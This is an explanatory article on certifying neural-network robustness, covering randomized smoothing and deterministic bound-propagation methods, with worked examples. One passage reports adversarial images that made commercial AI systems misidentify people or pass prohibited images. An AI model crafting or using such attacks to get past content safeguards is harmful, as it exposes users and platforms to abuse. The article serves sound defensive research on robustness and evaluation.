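# Randomized smoothing compared with deterministic certification of neural networks

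## What it means to certify a prediction

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size to a particular input can alter a neural network's prediction. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which are highly accurate on ordinary photographs but can fail on ones altered too slightly for a person to notice. Many researchers turned to proofs because trial-and-error fixes had worked poorly. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and draws a statistical conclusion from the outputs, so its proofs hold with high probability. Deterministic methods work from the network's weights and structure without random sampling, so their conclusions don't depend on chance.

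### Adversarial examples

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. They then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. This is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record on GoogLeNet's scale, and the two pictures look identical. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

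Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect arithmetically. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n. Each value moves by only ε, but the total change grows with the number of inputs, and a 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528. Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. Adversarial examples therefore take little computation to find, but, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, people rarely encounter small ones by accident.

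This weakness has persisted through many generations of models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used a technique from 2016 to craft altered images on publicly available vision models. They then submitted the images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights they could not see. In hundreds of attempts to make six such systems misidentify people or let prohibited images through, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

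### Why surviving an attack proves little

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the error fastest. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step in that direction and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. A defender can run this attack on a test set and report how many images the network still classifies correctly. However, the attack may have missed a permitted change that would fool the network on some of those images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 attack steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same permitted size that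 made the network classify the image as a "two".

Published defences have repeatedly failed in this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their creators claimed that they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradient, which stops the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Some cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable derivative. Because that step left the image nearly unchanged, the researchers could treat it as doing nothing when computing gradients. With this and related methods, they broke six defences completely and the seventh in part.

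Better testing has not solved the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warned that existing attacks had been tuned to earlier defences and could easily fail on a new one, and by 2020 nearly every defence paper included attacks designed for its own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one using known tools. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A defender has to rule out every attack, because a single successful one refutes the defence.

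Adversarial training also lacks a proof, but it held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. This method generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that networks trained this way are still significantly more accurate on ordinary images, and more resistant to known attacks, than networks trained for certification.

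### How large a change

A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. That statement is the threat model, and here it is usually a ball, meaning all inputs whose distance from the original is below some radius. The distance depends on the norm. If the attacker adds $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ to the n colour values of an image, then

- the L2 norm is $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$, ordinary straight-line distance;
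- the L-infinity norm is the largest single $|\delta_i|$.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. An L2 radius of 0.5 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. The table gives the largest change, in brightness steps, that each ball allows when every value changes by the same amount.

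| Colour values changed | L2 radius 0.5 | L-infinity radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 13 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8 |
| 3,072 (a whole 32-by-32 colour image) | 2.3 | 8 |
| 150,528 (a whole 224-by-224 colour image) | 0.33 | 8 |

Each entry in the L2 column is 127.5 divided by the square root of the number of values changed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the same conversion for a radius of 1.0. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, are 32 by 32. The larger size is common for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

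Neither ball contains the other. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74, far outside the 0.5 ball. Changing a single value by 100/255 keeps the image inside the L2 ball, but the change is more than twelve times the L-infinity limit. The radii people use also vary with the data. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows common practice in using L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST radii are much larger, but its images are almost pure black and white, and a person can still read them after changes of that size.

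Both norms are rough measures of whether a person would notice a change. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to us but can lie far outside either norm's ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

A certified radius at an input x is a number r for which someone has proved that the classifier f satisfies $f(x+\delta) = f(x)$ for every change $\delta$ with norm below r. It is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input that f classifies differently, so that input may be further away than r.

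Deterministic methods often certify a prediction using the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) formulates this as finding the smallest value, over all points in the ball, of the correct class's score minus a rival's score. If that minimum is above zero for every rival, no point in the ball can change the prediction. The exact minimum is hard to find, but a lower bound above zero for each rival is enough.

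Results for a whole test set usually appear as two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it classifies correctly *and* for which the certified radius is at least r. Here are ten invented images, with L2 radii:

| Image | True class | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.90 |
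| 2 | dog | dog | 0.62 |
| 3 | ship | ship | 1.20 |
| 4 | truck | automobile | 0.70 |
| 5 | frog | frog | 0.31 |
| 6 | bird | bird | 0.55 |
| 7 | deer | horse | 0.20 |
| 8 | airplane | airplane | 0.10 |
| 9 | horse | horse | 0.27 |
| 10 | automobile | automobile | none |

Eight of the ten predictions are correct, so clean accuracy is 80%. At radius 0.25, images 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 count, so certified accuracy is 60%. At radius 0.5, only images 1, 2, 3 and 6 count, so certified accuracy drops to 40%. Image 4 has a radius of 0.70 but doesn't count at either radius because its prediction is wrong.

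Now suppose an attack of size 0.5 changes the predictions for images 8 and 10 but fails on the other correct ones. Accuracy under attack is then 60%. The true share of images that are both correct and robust at 0.5 is between 40% and 60%, because images 5 and 9 withstood the attack but haven't been proved robust. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so careful papers report both.

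Some methods compute a radius for each image, as in the table. Others determine only whether they can certify the prediction at a radius fixed in advance. Brau and colleagues observe that these methods could in principle also find a radius for each image by binary search, though each radius tested requires a new run.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a prediction that some permitted change to the input would alter. A sound verifier is also *complete* if an adversarial example exists whenever it fails to certify a prediction. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to certify a prediction, the network may be fragile at that input or the verifier's bounds may be too loose, and the failure alone does not show which.

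*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that complete verifiers often show adversarially trained networks to be strongly robust, while common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. Low certified accuracy can therefore be due to the verifier as much as to the network.

Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. In the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. Li and colleagues also cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would.

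In practice, complete verifiers have a time limit. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample, or run out of time. Under the 2026 rules, set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The penalty makes guessing a bad strategy, and users of certificates should take roughly the same view of it. When Gowal and colleagues computed certified accuracy with a complete solver, they allowed ten minutes per image, then fell back on a looser method, and counted any image still unresolved as attackable. So even a complete verifier usually gives only a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

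The meaning of "exact" varies between papers. Cohen and colleagues use it to mean complete, while Cullen and colleagues apply it to deterministic methods in general, including interval bounds, which are incomplete.

### Stable predictions and correct ones

Image 4 in the table shows a truck that the network labels "automobile", with a certified radius of 0.70. The certificate is valid, and it proves that the network makes the same mistake for every change of size below 0.70. As an extreme example, Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. Certified accuracy can screen out such cases on a test set, where the true labels are known, but not in deployment, where there are no labels to check against.

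Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an attacker has already tampered with the input, since adversarial examples can themselves receive certificates. They are right, but a certified radius at least as large as the attacker's limit rules out tampering that changed the predicted class. Suppose the attacker can move an image by less than 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of at least 0.5. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so it must have the same predicted class. An adversarial example's certified radius can be no larger than its distance from the correctly classified original. This reasoning requires knowing the attacker's limit, and it does not show that the model classified the original correctly.

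Robustness is also distinct from certifiability. A network's prediction may stay the same throughout the ball even though no available method can prove it, and many adversarially trained networks seem to be partly in this position. Conversely, a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$ is easy to certify even when it is fragile. The exact distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$, so certification takes one line of arithmetic, but the certified radii are tiny if the inputs lie close to the boundary.

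### Four families of methods and two kinds of guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns the original network, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier that returns the class the base classifier picks most often under random noise. It derives a radius from that class's margin over the other classes. The method is black-box, so it uses only the network's predictions, but it requires many of them. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate the margin.

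Bound propagation starts from the range of permitted inputs and computes guaranteed ranges for the outputs, layer by layer. The simplest version takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but its ranges can be very loose unless the network was trained to keep them tight, which is called certified training.

Complete verifiers usually start with such bounds and, if the bounds are inconclusive, split the problem into smaller cases until they have proved every case or found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, works this way and runs the bound computations on graphics processors.

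Lipschitz networks have a known limit on their Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. That limit and the margin from a single run of the network are enough to calculate a certified radius.

The last three families give deterministic certificates and are white-box methods, meaning they need the network's architecture and weights. Smoothing gives a certificate that holds with high probability, and the user chooses the failure probability. Cohen and colleagues set it at 0.001, so for each input there was at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returned a radius within which the smoothed classifier was not robust. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a Lipschitz network, argues that even this rate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, though that judgement depends on how much harm a false certificate would do. False certificates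 come from unrepresentative samples of the certifier's random noise. A correct certificate covers every change within the radius, so the 0.1% is not the share of attacks that succeed.

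## Certifying a prediction by randomized smoothing

The noise is usually Gaussian, with an independent normal draw of mean zero and standard deviation σ added to each colour value of an image x. The class that the base classifier f assigns to a noisy copy counts as one vote, and the smoothed classifier g returns the class most likely to receive a vote. Nobody can calculate the vote probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a certifier estimates them by counting votes.

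### The theorem

Suppose the top class, A, has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that g still returns A after any change to the image with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. Since the class probabilities add up to one, $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$. Substituting that value gives the simpler formula that most papers use, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size or any other classifier.

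To see why it holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ and leaves its shape alone. The certifier knows what share of the original cloud f assigns to A but doesn't know where those points lie. In the worst case, all the points that f assigns to other classes lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. For Gaussian noise, the ratio between the moved cloud's density and the original's depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x. After the move, A's probability is

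$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right),$$

which stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the limit is the same whichever way δ points, and the protected region is a ball. (The result is also a Lipschitz bound: $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.)

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28, while certified radii are mostly below 2.

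R is the largest radius that can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fits the same probabilities and its prediction changes just beyond R. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no predictions, and R equals the exact distance to the boundary. Neural networks usually do better than the worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radii, they found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. They also constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version never changes its prediction, even though its certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero.

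### From votes to a radius

The certification procedure has five steps.

1. Fix σ for the whole classifier, and train f on images with noise of that strength.
2. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
3. Set those votes aside, classify a fresh batch of n noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes k for A.
4. From k and n, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
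5. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 4 is the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson interval (1934). It is the smallest p for which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability above α. If the true $p_A$ were lower, a count this high would occur in at most one run in a thousand. Software can compute the bound as the α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Many statistical libraries return a two-sided interval, so Cohen and colleagues set its total error probability to 2α and use only the lower end.

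The guarantee still holds if the guess in step 2 is wrong. The fresh votes give a valid bound for whichever class was guessed from the first batch. If that class isn't the true winner, its bound will almost always fall short of one half, so the procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that most votes tend to go to a single class, so 100 copies are enough for the guess.

For a worked example, let σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and suppose 99,000 votes go to A. The observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.98899. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.98899)$ is about 2.290, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145, or about 1.15. If 0.99 were the exact probability, the radius would be 1.163, so the sampling uncertainty costs less than 2% of it. Other counts, with the same settings, give:

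| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | abstain |
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.120 |
| 80,000 | 0.7961 | 0.414 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 0.632 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |

Of 10,000 votes, the last 1,000 add more to the certified radius than the first 9,000. A large radius therefore needs a base classifier that is almost never wrong under noise.

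Abstaining at one half discards some inputs that the full theorem could certify. If A has probability 0.45 and the runner-up has 0.10, the two-probability formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, whereas the simple formula certifies no radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this loss matters most at large σ, where votes scatter over more classes. Using the two-probability formula requires bounding several interdependent probabilities at once. One valid way is to divide α among the classes, as *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does. Cohen and colleagues kept the simple version because the votes that do not go to A usually go to one runner-up, which makes $1 - p_A$ close to the true $p_B$.

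### The ceiling on the radius

Even if every vote goes to A, the certifier can't conclude that $p_A$ is 1. The Clopper-Pearson bound for a unanimous vote is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so no certified radius can exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. With α = 0.001, the limits are:

| Votes, all for A | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
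| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the largest certifiable radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues state that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

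In almost every published smoothing curve, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero because of the ceiling. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) calls these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls". The images at the edge may be robust much further out, but the votes are not enough to certify a larger radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) softens the drop slightly with a version of the interval that uses one extra random number. Its error rate is exactly α, whereas the standard interval's is often lower. For a unanimous vote of 100,000, the median radius rises from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ.

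The ceiling can also reveal errors in published figures. A summary table by Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 as the best setting for ImageNet at radius 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy. That can't be right, because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5 is 1.91. Their full results list the 19% under σ = 1.

### Choosing σ

The radius is proportional to σ, but stronger noise makes the images harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, which they retrained for each σ. The figures from the third column onward are percentages of the test set.

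| σ | Ceiling | Clean accuracy | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

Every zero in the table is at a radius above the maximum certifiable for its σ. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 30 points but makes it possible to certify 14% of images at radius 1.5. Súkeník and colleagues cite earlier work showing that smoothing shrinks compact decision regions as σ grows, which makes accuracy uneven across classes.

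Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels halves the noise's standard deviation and keeps most of the image's content. Cohen and colleagues used this to show that doubling the resolution allows twice the σ and twice the certified radius. An L2 radius of 1 is therefore less demanding on ImageNet than its size alone suggests.

The theorem compares votes at x with votes at x + δ under the same noise, so the proof no longer applies if a rule for choosing σ picks a different value at x + δ. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also warns about this flaw in methods that adapt the noise to the input. Such methods are motivated by the fact that the best σ varies between images, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that it differs substantially between CIFAR-10 test images. Súkeník and colleagues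 worked out how little variation in σ the standard style of proof can tolerate. For a CIFAR-10 image with $p_A = 0.999$, it can't certify any nearby point whose σ is less than 95.3% of the image's own. For ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%.

Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by proving that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, even if it varies elsewhere. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and the usual procedure certifies that this choice stays the same within some radius. The main classifier then certifies the class using the chosen σ. Each step uses half of α, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The method adds about 60% to the computation at inference. On CIFAR-10, it improved certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7%, in relative terms, at radii 0.5,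 0.75 and 1.0.

### What the certificate covers in use

The certificate applies to g, the classifier defined by the exact vote probabilities, and gives no guarantee about the original network f. If a system certifies an image by smoothing but then answers with a single run of f, the certificate doesn't cover that answer.

Using g to make predictions also takes votes, though far fewer than certification does, because the system needs only the winner and not a precise estimate of $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the top two classes with a binomial test and abstains unless the lead is significant at level α. With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the results were:

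| Votes per prediction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most of the abstentions at 100 votes were on images that g misclassifies, so the smaller sample lowers accuracy by only about four points. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) gives ten votes as an example of a small sample for prediction, but even ten unanimous votes have a p-value of 0.002, so this test would abstain on every input at α = 0.001.

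An attacker can also exploit the difference between g and its sampled version. Near the edge of the certified ball, A's true probability may be only just above one half. The theorem still holds, but a small sample isn't enough to determine which class is ahead. In the worked example, with a radius of 1.145, the worst-case probability of A is 0.90 after a change of size 0.5 and 0.61 after a change of size 1.0. At 0.61, a 100-vote prediction would abstain about 85% of the time. Avoiding abstentions as well as wrong answers requires using more votes or relying on a radius smaller than the certified one.

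### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any f, but smoothing a network trained only on clean images yields almost no certificates. In a space with thousands of dimensions, noisy images lie far from all the clean ones, so ordinary training doesn't prepare the network to classify the noisy inputs that determine the vote. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. On CIFAR-10, standard smoothing of a network trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and 0.0% at radius 1, compared with 63.4% and 21.8% for a network trained with noise. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0 was 0.4% without noise in training and 56.5% with it.

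The training noise should match σ. When Cohen and colleagues varied it while holding σ at 0.5, any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to lower it more than too much. The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of the classifier without retraining it, as Carlini and colleagues did with a diffusion model. The denoiser and classifier together then serve as f.

Lin and colleagues propose a third approach, which replaces the votes with draws from a distribution fitted to the network's behaviour near the clean image. Without noise training, they report 75.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, compared with 0.0% using real votes. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because 100,000 real votes determine $p_A$ to within about half a percentage point. The Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for sampling error in the draws from the fitted distribution but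 not for error in the fit, so their figures should not count as certificates in the sense of the theorem.

### Common mistakes

If the same votes both pick the class and set its bound, the winner's count is biased upwards. Suppose two classes split the votes evenly in the long run. For a class named in advance, the bound exceeds one half in at most 0.1% of runs, but for whichever class comes out ahead, it can do so in up to 0.2%. This effect is too small to notice in a results table, but the mistake is visible in the code, which draws one batch of votes instead of two.

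If 100,000 votes fall just short of certifying a target radius, drawing more and testing again is invalid because, as Voráček explains, the first test has already used all of the allowed error probability α. Sample sizes that vary between images are a warning sign, unless the paper states how it divides α among the tests. Voráček proposes using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true probability. One version tests only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and allots α/(k(k+1)) to the test after $2^k$ votes. These shares never total more than α, however long the sampling continues.

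**Choosing σ on the test data.** Running several values of σ on each test image and keeping the largest radius produces the invalid per-image certificates described above. Readers can recognize this error by a single curve that combines the high clean accuracy of a small σ with the large certified radii of a large one. In a milder form, which is standard practice, papers try σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best result at each radius. Each entry then comes from a real classifier, but no single classifier achieves the whole row. Readers can see this when a paper prints the clean accuracy for each entry. In Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results, clean accuracy falls from 82.8% at radius 0.5 to 60.0% at radius 2.0. Choosing σ on separate validation images avoids both problems.

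Dropping abstentions from the denominator inflates certified accuracy, because an abstention counts as a failure at every radius, including zero. If a certifier abstains on 50 of 500 images and certifies 200 correctly, its certified accuracy is 40%, but dividing by the 450 answered images gives 44.4%. Readers can sometimes detect this error from the reported percentage, since a correctly computed percentage for 500 images is always a multiple of 0.2.

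An approximate confidence interval can overstate the certified radius. When the vote is unanimous, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, so the lower bound on the top class's probability is 1 and the radius is infinite. The clearest sign of this error is a radius above the maximum that an exact interval allows. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* warns of overestimates at extreme probabilities and in small samples, and the largest certified radii always come from extreme probabilities.

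A certified radius can be misreported if the noise and the radius are measured on different scales. Many networks expect standardized inputs, which for CIFAR-10 means dividing colour values by about 0.2. Adding noise after that step gives radii about five times too large if they are read on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Cohen and colleagues added the noise first and standardized afterwards. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion model takes inputs from −1 to 1, so they halved their radii before reporting them. Comparing a radius with the ceiling doesn't reveal this error, because σ and the radius grow by the same factor, so the reader has to check the scale on which the paper defines σ.

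## Certifying a trained network by bounding its outputs

Smoothing only queries the network, but a verifier that has the weights can calculate how far the outputs could move as the input ranges over the whole ball. Computing this exactly is slow, so verifiers start with a quick overestimate and tighten it where needed. Interval bound propagation is the fastest method, linear relaxation is tighter, and branch and bound is exact if it finishes.

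A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and its output is

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) records only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Here $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so IBP bounds y between 0 and 4, and the proof fails. An output of 4 would need both neurons to equal 2, which requires $x_1 = 2$, a value outside the input range. IBP can't rule this out because the intervals don't record that the two neurons share their inputs.

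For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, Gowal and colleagues store each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. The next layer's values are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval separately. For a classifier, they also subtract the rival class's final weights from the correct class's before computing any bounds. This bounds the margin directly, and it is tighter than bounding the two scores separately and comparing the worst cases.

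### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron between two straight lines, which preserves some of its dependence on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If that range doesn't include both signs, the ReLU is already linear. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*, and its output satisfies

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

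The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which intervals could not achieve, but 3 is still above 2.5.

The slope α affects lower bounds. Using the same α for both neurons gives $y \ge 2\alpha x_1$, which can be as low as −2α. With α = 1 the bound is −2, and with α = 0 it is 0, the true minimum. No single slope is best for every neuron, so the refinement α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early gives a looser bound that still holds.

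*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the standard method for deep networks. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower linear bound according to the sign of its coefficient. The result is a single linear function of the input, $a \cdot x + c$. Over an L-infinity ball of radius ε around $x_0$, its minimum is $a \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Over an L2 ball, $\|a\|_2$ replaces $\|a\|_1$. The method also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

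CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and computing those ranges accounts for most of its computation. For a network of L layers with w neurons each, Li and colleagues give the amount of computation as proportional to $Lw^2$ for intervals and $Lw^3$ for linear bounds. For complete methods, the worst case is $2^{Lw}$.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting unstable neurons into two cases, on and off. Each split makes one neuron exactly linear but replaces one problem with two. In the example, splitting the first neuron settles one case, and the other needs a second split.

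| First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | not split | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 |
| on | not split | x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 3 |
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The first, third and fourth rows cover every input, and the output is at most 2 in each, so the property holds. The bound is exact because the input (1, 0) produces an output of 2. If the limit had been 1.5, the same input would have been a counterexample.

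In larger networks, the splits also restrict which inputs remain possible, and plain CROWN ignores this. Suppose both neurons in the example are off. Their inputs add up to $2x_1$, so $x_1$ must be negative. If a later layer used $x_1$, plain CROWN would still use 1 as its upper bound. Linear programming solvers handle such restrictions, but they are slow and don't run well on graphics processors.

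Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built the restrictions into the linear bound itself. When both neurons are off, subtracting non-negative multiples of their inputs can only raise the right-hand side, so

$$x_1 \le x_1 - \beta_1(x_1 + x_2) - \beta_2(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0.$$

Setting both multipliers to one half makes the right-hand side 0, which is the correct bound. Any non-negative multipliers are valid, so gradient ascent can tune them together with the slopes. Wang and colleagues proved that the best choice gives the same bound as linear programming when both methods use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. Recomputing those ranges as well can give a tighter bound than the linear program.

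Once a case fixes every unstable neuron, the network is linear and the bound is exact, apart from rounding errors. Some combinations of splits are contradictory, so no input satisfies them. Plain CROWN can't detect these contradictions, so combining it with splitting does not give a complete verifier. β-CROWN can detect them because its multipliers can then improve the bound without limit.

### Why exact verification is hard

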